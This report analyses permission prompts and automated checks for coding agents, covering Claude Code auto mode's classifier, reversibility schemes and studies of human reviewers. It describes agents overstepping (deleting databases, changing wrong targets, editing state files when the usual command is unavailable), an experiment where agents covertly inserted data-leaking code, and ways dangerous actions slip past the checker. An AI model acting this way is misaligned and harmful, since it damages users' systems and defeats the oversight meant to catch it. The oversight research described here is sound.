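A check before an action makes a difference only if the action is wrong and the check catches it. Call the chance that the action is wrong *p*, and the chance that the check catches a wrong action *q*. Even a mistake stopped in time costs something, such as a minute to ask the agent again. The check is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × (loss if found later − loss if stopped now) > cost of the check.

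Suppose a check takes 15 seconds. The shop's agent is about to edit a file and delete a database. The programmer could roll back the edit, but the database has no usable backup and would take 40 hours to rebuild. All the numbers here are invented except *q*.

| | File edit | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the action is wrong (*p*) | 5% | 1% |
| Loss if found later | 5 minutes | 2,400 minutes |
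| Loss if stopped now | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Average saving per check if *q* = 0.136 | 1.6 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| Average saving per check if *q* = 0.89 | 11 seconds | 21 minutes |

A 15-second check is justified before the deletion at either value of *q*, but not before the rounding change. The two values are the shares of dangerous commands that human testers and Claude Code's automated check stopped in Anthropic's experiment. Those commands were planted, so the values don't show how often a check catches an ordinary mistake. For the rounding change, *q* is probably close to zero, since the line looked fine. For the deletion, the check would be justified even if it caught only about one wrong deletion in a hundred.

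If an undo window let the shop restore the database in 30 minutes, the average saving at *q* = 0.136 would fall to 2.4 seconds, and a prompt would no longer be worthwhile. But if one time in ten nobody noticed until the window had closed, the average loss would be 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 2,400 = 267 minutes, the saving would rise to 22 seconds, and the prompt would be worthwhile again.

The chance of a wrong action also varies greatly with the request. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches, each worded in 32 ways that ranged from exact to vague. With permission prompts off, the agents changed the wrong thing or more than they should have in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent and model. Vague descriptions of the target caused most of the wrong-target errors. The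 agents were almost as willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, so users can't count on them to slow down on their own when a mistake would be permanent.

### How Claude Code's automated check works

Auto mode in Claude Code is a version of the mixed scheme. According to Anthropic's documentation, it applies the user's own rules first, except any broad enough to allow arbitrary programs, such as the common rule for running any Python program. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check. Nearly everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to a second AI model that can block it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits in the project can skip the check because people can review them through version control.

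The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code leaves out the agent's explanations, which could lead the checker to a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick yes-or-no pass errs towards blocking, and the model then reasons more carefully about whatever that pass flags. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the careful pass cut wrongful blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

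The check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. By default it stops an agent from force-pushing, migrating live databases, mass-deleting cloud storage or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. In the run that converted the shop to two-decimal prices, it should have stopped the migration and the deletion of the settings file. It would have let the agent push to the team's repository, although nobody can fully undo a push. That fits the decision rule, because most pushes are intended and a revert fixes most of the bad ones.

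A command such as `git reset --hard` is dangerous only when there is uncommitted work, so Claude Code runs `git status` first and passes the result to the second model.

A user can lift many of the blocks by specifically approving an action in the conversation. "You can force-push" isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. The check also enforces limits that the user states, such as "don't push", but these can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to permission prompts. In an unattended run there may be nobody to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work.

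In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the second model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR", for example, hasn't approved a forced push. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the check. When the usual command for a cleanup job wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The second model also missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it, and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

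The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. The test also used requests designed to be hard, so 81.0% isn't the miss rate in daily use. But it shows that the folder where an action takes place is a poor guide to whether someone can undo it.

### Whether the check prevents harm in real use

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action and how severe the harm was from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every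 other severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anyone who followed that advice did their riskiest work in manual mode, and mistakes in that work were more likely to reach 7 on the scale. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so the people using it may also have been more experienced with agents.

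The flagging could also produce the gap. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions might trigger more flags because they tend to run longer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule this out.

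Errors by the grading model would matter less if they affected both groups equally, but nobody outside Anthropic has checked whether they did. Anthropic ran the whole analysis and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The result is still some evidence against the worry that removing prompts increases serious damage, since a large increase should have been visible, but it is weak evidence that auto mode more than halves the damage.

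### Making more actions reversible

Instead of checking an action beforehand, people can change the system to make the action reversible. The simplest example is delayed deletion, such as Railway's 48-hour window. It works only if the window is longer than people usually take to notice a mistaken deletion and covers every delete command the agent can use.

Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. The shop can give its backup program an account that can add copies but not remove them. It can also keep the password off any machine where the agent works, since the agent at PocketOS found its access token in an unrelated file.

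A trial run shows what a command would do without doing it. Before deleting old orders, the agent can count how many match its search. If it expected 200 and gets 48,000, the search is wrong. Many databases also let a user make a change, look at the result and then cancel it, but the agent's tool has to support this. Waghmare and Sufi tried a database tool that made each update final before it returned, so the later command to cancel could not undo it. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services keep changes tentative until someone confirms them, and offer lightweight private copies where an agent can experiment.

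Outgoing messages can wait in a queue for much longer than the few seconds that some mail programs allow. If the shop's emails go out an hour after the agent writes them, the owner has time to check them. The delay helps only if someone opens the queue, but seeing all 60 emails together makes a faulty template easier to spot than in 60 separate prompts.

Jobs that involve several outside services usually need compensating actions, as in the sagas of Garcia-Molina and Salem. A database normally treats a job as a single transaction that either completes or leaves no trace, but a long transaction can hold up everyone else's work. A saga avoids this by making each step final as soon as it is done. If a later step fails, the saga compensates for the earlier ones in reverse order, which can limit the damage if a compensating action also fails. Suppose the shop reserves an item, charges the customer's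 card and then fails to book a courier. The saga refunds the card and then releases the item. If it released the item first and the refund failed, another customer might buy the item before the first got their money back.

Agents choose their steps as they go, so a programmer can't write the recovery for every route in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe a system that logs each action. When an action fails, RAC tries it again, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it works backwards through the log and runs a compensating action for each step, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". These pairs come from the tool's description or the developer, and a language model guesses any that are missing. On difficult tasks, RAC was at least 1.5 times as fast and economical as systems that leave recovery to a language model.

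RAC starts a rollback when something fails, so an email sent with the wrong price won't trigger one unless developers have thought of that error and described it for RAC to look for. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. A rollback could therefore skip an email that the agent had already sent and still finish without an error. Developers can reduce the problem by making the email the last step, after everything that might fail.

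Like restoring an old file, a compensating action can erase later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent created a database table, another user added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's work erased the row. In another test, a colleague committed after the agent did, and the standard command for going back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's. A safer undo first checks whether anything has changed since the agent acted and, if so, leaves the decision to a person.

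Little research on agents has covered this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback. None reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took. The 27 is an estimate, because two people who coded a sample of the works agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. It also combines undoing changes to an agent's own memory, reversing half-finished jobs and undoing effects on the outside world, the last of which Ding and colleagues say is rarer still. They searched specifically for work on rollback, so their count may well overstate its share of the field. However, the survey covers mainly research papers, and many commercial coding tools have some kind of undo.

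### Who decides what can be undone

The main objection to the mixed scheme is that someone has to classify actions correctly in advance. If they label an irreversible action as reversible, it runs without a check and nobody can undo it afterwards.

Tools are hard to classify by how reversible their effects are. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools, with AI assistance, into five classes from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then reviewed a sample and gave 148 ratings. Only 75 matched the original label, even though both sets of labels came from the same small team, and another 67 were stricter. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count a notification that other people might see. The comparison doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed and neither set of labels is known to be right.

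Toolmakers can also mark their own tools as read-only or destructive under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these marks into their five classes, the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 tools. The marks cannot show that a compensating action exists. For 20 of the tools, relying on the marks would have let an action run that Waghmare and Sufi's labels would have held for approval.

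A single label saying whether an action is reversible can be wrong even when the person who chose it was careful. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but returned an empty box in Safari. All three browsers lost text in a box with formatting.

One answer is to treat every unfamiliar action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do. In the earlier example, an unnecessary check takes 15 seconds, while skipping the check on a database deletion loses 3.3 minutes on average, even at *q* = 0.136. Checking all unfamiliar actions would therefore save time if more than about one in 13 were as dangerous as that deletion. But people who see too many prompts stop reading them, which lowers *q* for the prompts that matter.

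The mixed scheme doesn't always reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, mostly from simulated customer service. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Requiring approval only for the most severe actions would have cut this to 1,087, but in a separate set of attacks it would have caught only 9 of 29 harmful actions, while their rules caught all 29. Much of customer service consists of bookings, payments and messages, which are hard to undo. A programming agent mostly edits files, which is easier to undo, so the scheme should reduce prompts more there.

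*POLAR* scores how reversible an action is from 0 to 1, instead of classing it as reversible or not. A person describes in advance how to undo each tool's effects, and states how confident they are in that description and how much would still be lost after the undo. If that person is 90% confident that the shop can cancel an order and sets the loss at 10%, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81, just above the 0.80 that POLAR requires. With a loss of 20%, the score would be 0.72 and POLAR would refuse the action. Sending an email scores 0, and so does any sequence that includes one, because a sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

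POLAR has a score that lets users adjust how strict it is, and it reports which step caused a refusal. But it still depends on accurate descriptions. If the person who wrote them forgot to record that a tool sends a message, POLAR may approve it.

POLAR had mixed results in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the agents' average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of six models and three businesses, with the largest gains for weaker models on the airline tasks. In the shop, POLAR often refused returns and exchanges because they involve the outside world, although customers may legitimately ask for them. One model's average score there fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

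Even the airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. In a test with one of the weaker models, the researchers removed every way of undoing an action except an exact reversal. None of the airline tools has an exact reversal, so POLAR refused nearly every change, yet the improvement was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Refusing most changes may simply have prevented a weak model from making mistakes. The task scores also don't measure prevented harm.

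POLAR's score measures how hard an action is to undo but not how likely it is to be wrong, and the decision rule needs both. A return that the customer has just asked for is hard to reverse but probably right, so a quick confirmation would be a better check than a refusal. POLAR has a setting that asks the customer to confirm, but there are no verified results on how well it works.

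## What a single laboratory session can and cannot observe

The decision rule for prompts used 13.6% as the share of dangerous commands that a person stops. That figure comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, which recorded only one click per person. It therefore can't show whether a tester who approved the command would later have noticed and repaired the damage, as checking afterwards requires. Most other experiments on supervising agents have a similar limit because they take place in one sitting.

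### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text had changed.

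Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check, which blocked 937. The published counts are enough to work out how people and the check compare, command by command:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of those it missed. So people and the check seem to miss some of the same commands, and asking people to approve commands as well would have added very little.

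Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Tedium may not fully explain the drop. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. If so, part of the drop came from quick clickers making up more of the group by that point.

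### A coding agent that sabotages the task

Researchers at Northeastern University ran a longer and more realistic study, according to *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. 107 developers each spent five hours building an online shop in Python with one of four leading coding agents. The work came in five parts, each of which had to pass continuous integration. The agent also had a hidden goal of adding malicious code that would leak customers' personal data. The customer data were invented.

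These developers should have been better than most at noticing malicious code, since 86% reported a background related to security and 70% reported more than three years of coding experience. Yet they committed the malicious code in 83 of the 88 sessions (94%) that had no warning system. With only five successes, the true detection rate for such developers could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%.

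In the other 19 sessions, a cheaper AI model watched the agent and showed the developer security warnings. It flagged 16 of the 19 attempts, and the share of sessions that ended with the malicious code in the project fell to 63%. But 9 of the 16 developers who saw a correct, clearly displayed warning merged the code anyway. Six of those nine had barely reviewed the code. "I'm always used to clicking approve directly," one participant said. Some developers asked the agent about the suspicious code, then accepted a plausible explanation.

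The developers' trust in coding agents averaged 3.52 on a five-point scale before the session and 3.71 after it, then fell to 2.98 once the researchers told them about the sabotage. The developers had apparently judged the agent by whether the tests passed. Those who caught the sabotage had started with less trust than those who missed it (3.18 against 3.56).

The researchers had instructed the agents to sabotage the work, so the 94% figure does not measure how often agents sabotage work unprompted. The study also covered only one application and one kind of attack.

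### When an approval counts as a miss

Suppose the shop's agent asks to run a clean-up command that will also delete the folder of invoice templates. The programmer, who committed the templates ten minutes ago, approves without reading, later sees 40 deleted files in the diff, and restores them with one git command. Suppose another command deletes the only copy of the customer database, and the programmer approves that too. Researchers who record only the click would count both approvals as misses, although the programmer could undo the first in a minute and the second destroyed the shop's customer records.

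Scoring an approval as a miss therefore presupposes that the prompt was the last check. As before, *q* is the share of dangerous commands that people refuse. Call *r* the share of approved ones whose damage someone later notices and fully reverses. The share that does lasting harm is

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*).

With *q* = 0.136, 86% of the dangerous commands cause lasting harm if *r* is 0, 43% if *r* is 0.5, and 9% if *r* is 0.9. Anthropic's experiment measured *q* but provides no information about *r*.

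Anthropic's comparison between people and its automated check is less sensitive to later checking. The testers let through 910 harmful commands and the automated check let through 116, or 7.8 times fewer. If later checking undid 90% of the damage in both groups, 91 and about 12 harmful commands would remain, and the ratio would be the same. The ratio would change only if later checking worked better for one group, for instance because people recognise the effects of a command sooner when they have at least seen it. The result is therefore decent evidence that the automated check stops more harmful commands at the prompt than an inattentive person does, but poor evidence of how much damage such a person ends up with.

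The Northeastern researchers recorded a failure only if the malicious code was in the project at the end of the session. By then the developer could have read the diff, run the program and checked the test results. So their 94% figure already reflects the after-the-fact checking that developers do before they commit, but not anything that might happen between the commit and the release.

### Whether the missing pieces would have helped

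Critics of such experiments point to several differences from ordinary work. Some of these differences apply to only one of the two experiments, and removing others would probably not have improved the results much.

The most obvious difference between a laboratory session and real use is the time available to discover a problem. Anthropic's measurement ended at the click, so it could not include later discoveries. In the Northeastern study, malicious code that an agent added early in the job remained while the developer built the rest, and almost nobody found it. Other experiments compress time much further. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants followed an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions in about 15 minutes. If the assistant put a flight in the calendar at the wrong hour, a real user would have the whole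 day to notice, but a participant had only a few minutes.

The participants also had no stake in the projects. Someone who will never open the code again has little reason to read it closely. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, who said they check less when little depends on the result. One said they wouldn't use the AI's output directly for a "high-priority or high-value" task.

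Owners know things about their own systems that a tester can't. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes an online game in which players judged an agent's commands over 40,000 plays. Some prompts were impossible to judge fairly because players couldn't know how the user's computer was set up. For example, a command that reads the user's shell settings exposes passwords if the user keeps them there, but is much less risky if they are stored elsewhere.

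But a laboratory can also make people more careful than usual, and Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which recorded ten developers in a timed session with GitHub's Copilot, lists observation, fatigue, time pressure and visible test failures as possible influences on their behavior. Some of these would increase checking and others would reduce it. The survey by Wu and colleagues also found little sign that developers look more closely when the stakes are higher, despite what people say in interviews. So the 13.6% could be too low or too high as a guide to how people treat their own projects.

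Neither experiment had a colleague to review the work or a customer to complain about it. The Northeastern study did have a test service, but the tests passed with the malicious code in place, and the passing tests seem to have raised the developers' trust. Real projects often lack a reviewer too. Duma and colleagues found that most agent pull requests on GitHub get no recorded human review.

A reviewer would also have trouble knowing where to look. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merged agent pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't, using signals available at the time of the merge. The signals had almost identical distributions in the two groups. One signal, the number of commits, stood out, but only within the same repository, where a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix.

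The objection is strongest when nothing harmful runs. An Anthropic tester who approved a deletion would have found every file still in place, with no damage to notice or repair. People who routinely commit before a run would have recovered from a real deletion in a minute, but their results didn't reflect this. In the Northeastern study, the malicious code really was in the project, and a developer could have found and removed it. Only its consequences were missing, because the customers were invented and couldn't report misuse of their data.

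A person's habits with agents take months to form. In Anthropic's usage records, the share of sessions under full auto-approve was still rising after several hundred sessions. Over that time a programmer may learn to commit first and read the diff afterwards, and an unfamiliar test environment leaves no room for that routine. But habits can also lead people to check less, and the best long-term evidence suggests that they do.

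*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests on GitHub. They wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. From the early period to the late one, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. When they pooled all the reviews and sorted them by the reviewer's experience at the time, approval rose from 27.9% in the least experienced tenth to 42.4% in the most experienced. The smaller rise is the safer figure because it compares the same people with themselves.

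Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues, not closer reading.

Reviewers may have been right to approve more, since the agents were updated during those months and their code may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. They found that the size of agents' pull requests stayed flat. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell, so a general drift towards leniency is unlikely. These findings are a reason to study people for months, but not to expect that experienced people would do better than Anthropic's testers.

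### What a one-hour cut-off hides

How much a short session misses depends on how long errors usually stay hidden. Suppose that someone eventually finds every error, and that an undiscovered error has the same chance of coming to light in each hour. The delay then follows an exponential distribution. If half of the errors come to light within *m* hours, the share that people find within *t* hours is

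1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*).

If the median delay is three days, *m* is 72, and a one-hour session records 1 − 2^(−1/72), or about 1%, of the discoveries. A five-hour session records 4.7%. These figures assume that the agent makes all its mistakes at the start of the session. If the mistakes are spread evenly over a one-hour session, people have half an hour on average to notice each one, and the 1% drops to about 0.5%.

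The three-day median is invented. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues traced fixes made within 30 days, and half of them came in the first week. An exponential curve that matches this has a median of nearly eight days, so a one-hour session would record less than 0.4% of such fixes. This estimate is rough, and it overstates the typical delay in discovering errors in general, because the curve covers only errors that had already got past the merge and measures the time until they were fixed, not discovered.

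A session records a much larger share of errors if people notice most of them at once. If *a* is the share they notice immediately, and the others follow the exponential curve with a median of three days, a session of *t* hours records a share of *a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − 2^(−*t*/72)).

| Share noticed at once | Recorded in one hour | Recorded in five hours | Recorded in two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
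| 0% | 1% | 5% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 52% | 98% |
| 83% | 83% | 84% | 99% |

In the public reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users noticed the damage at once and another 10% noticed later. A one-hour session would therefore have recorded about 89% of the discoveries (83 out of 93). But such reports favour visible damage, so the cut-off may matter more for faults like the rounding bug, where the share noticed at once may be close to zero.

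In each row of the table, the one-hour result is nearly the same as the share noticed at once. A short session therefore measures immediate discovery reasonably well but is almost useless for measuring slower discovery. Extending the session from one hour to five hardly helps.

By this calculation, whether the sessions in the two experiments were too short depends on the kind of damage. Had Anthropic's dangerous commands really run, some would have caused damage visible within minutes, such as missing files, and one hour would have been enough to observe its discovery. The victim of a data leak may never find out, in which case no session would be long enough. The cut-off most limits research on ordinary faulty code, where problems tend to surface after days or weeks.

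### What laboratory sessions get right

If an agent sends the customer list to a stranger, no one can undo the disclosure. For an action like that, *r* is zero, the prompt is the last check, and an approval is a miss. Anthropic's experiment is therefore right to measure approvals at the prompt for such commands. Anthropic describes the commands it tested as clearly dangerous but doesn't list them, so outsiders can't tell how many a prepared user could have undone. In the Northeastern study, the last chance to prevent harm was just before release, because the malicious code could do no harm until the shop went live. A team that checked for unexpected network traffic before then might still have caught it.

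A laboratory session can include a review phase, as Dissanayake and colleagues' did. After their interviews, they had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, failed the supplied checks for another, and had a silent defect in the third, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied. The researchers had told them in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

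In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%). After seeing how their three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second round. Learning about a missed error may therefore change how people check their next piece of work, an effect that researchers can't see if they stop at the first click. But everyone received the feedback and had more practice by the second round, so practice could also explain the improvement.

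The extra care may not last long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

Participants also gave little sign of knowing when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect got through, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they fixed the defect. Someone who is sure the work is right has no reason to check it again the next day, so the error stays until a crash, a colleague or a customer reveals it.

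The seven advanced Python programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects, while the six beginners fixed 16.7%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use of agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check the agents' work.

Researchers who plant errors in a laboratory session can also count how many of them participants miss. Dissanayake and colleagues planted all 71 silent defects in their study, so they knew that participants had missed 43. Field studies such as the one by Tang and colleagues can't count the errors that nobody noticed.

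### Designs that could follow an error for weeks

To measure later checking, researchers would need to use known errors and give people enough time to find them. As a first estimate, if discovery delays follow an exponential curve with median *m*, recording a share *s* of all discoveries takes *m* × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)). Recording 95% therefore takes about 4.3 times the median delay, which is 13 days if the median is three days and 33 days if it is nearly eight.

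Real projects may need to be observed for longer still. Rahman and colleagues found that people had changed 9.6% of human-written lines within 14 days of the merge and 34.5% by the end of the study, so a two-week window would have recorded just over a quarter of those changes. Most of the changes weren't corrections, so these figures don't measure the rate at which people discover errors, but they show how much a short window can miss.

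Rahman and colleagues also show how to handle changes that haven't happened yet. If nobody had changed a line by the end, they recorded only that it had lasted at least that long. A study of errors could treat the ones nobody has found in the same way, but it would still need to follow all the errors for the same length of time.

The participants would work on their own projects, with their usual tools and colleagues, and the researchers would occasionally add errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose something close to this for workplaces in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, but they haven't tried it. They call the planted errors canaries, and suggest that an organisation could respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that an employer could reuse the results to judge performance, and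 that people may start working to satisfy the measure.

A research version could avoid some of this by withholding individual results from employers and asking each participant for consent. The planted errors must also be harmless. In the shop, the agent's tool could add a wrong postage rate to a preview page that customers can't open. The researchers would keep a list of every planted error, and a program would remove each one after a month or as soon as anyone tried to release it. For irreversible actions, the tool could queue a faulty email addressed to the researchers' own mailbox.

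These safeguards limit what the study can show. Because the program removes planted errors before release, researchers couldn't learn how often customers are the ones who find mistakes. Participants would also have to know about the planted errors in order to consent, and would probably look harder as a result, whereas Anthropic's testers didn't know what the vendor was measuring. Researchers could estimate that effect by comparing how long participants spend reading diffs before and after they join, and could reduce it by planting errors rarely enough that participants stop expecting them.

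A study would need a manageable number of participants. To estimate, within 10 percentage points, the share of planted errors that people find, it needs at most about 96 errors if each is independent (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1²). Errors planted with the same person aren't independent, because a careful person tends to catch several. With five errors per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the requirement is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, giving 173 errors, or 35 developers. Comparing a group that uses prompts with one that uses auto-approve to the same precision would take about four times as many developers.

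Session logs could show what happened between the error and its repair, for example whether the developer opened the diff, ran a test or asked the agent to explain itself. Baumann and colleagues have already connected logs to commits in SWE-chat, but connecting them correctly is difficult. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) describes a cautious method. It attributes a commit to a stretch of a session only if the output shows git creating or merging that commit, or if the commit lists the agent as co-author. It then matches the commit to the pull request and counts how many of the commit's lines are in the final merged version. If the evidence is ambiguous, the stretch gets no label.

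This avoids giving the agent credit for someone else's work, but it loses data, probably including cases where a person heavily reworked the agent's code, which would be the most useful for studying error repair. Logs also measure attention poorly. As *Beyond the Prompt* points out, an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading it, and someone may read without touching the keyboard. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who fixed a silent defect had spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Careful checking may therefore look like inactivity in the logs.

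No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted errors in people's own projects and followed them for weeks, though several have tried part of this. *DoubleAgents* (2025) brought ten people back for a second session the next day, but they were scheduling an imaginary seminar in a simulated environment. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* describes an experiment by Becker and colleagues in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in several large projects, or about 15 tasks per developer. That is enough work per person to observe habits, but the experiment measured how long the tasks took, not which errors the developers found. The developers estimated that the agent had made them 20% more productive, but their tasks had taken 19% longer, a misjudgement that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

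SWE-chat contains logs from real projects but no set of known errors. Yu and colleagues cover months of work, but their only measure of its quality is the reviewers' verdicts. The missing measurement is how many planted errors remain in a project after a month, when developers are randomly assigned to use either approval prompts or auto-approve.
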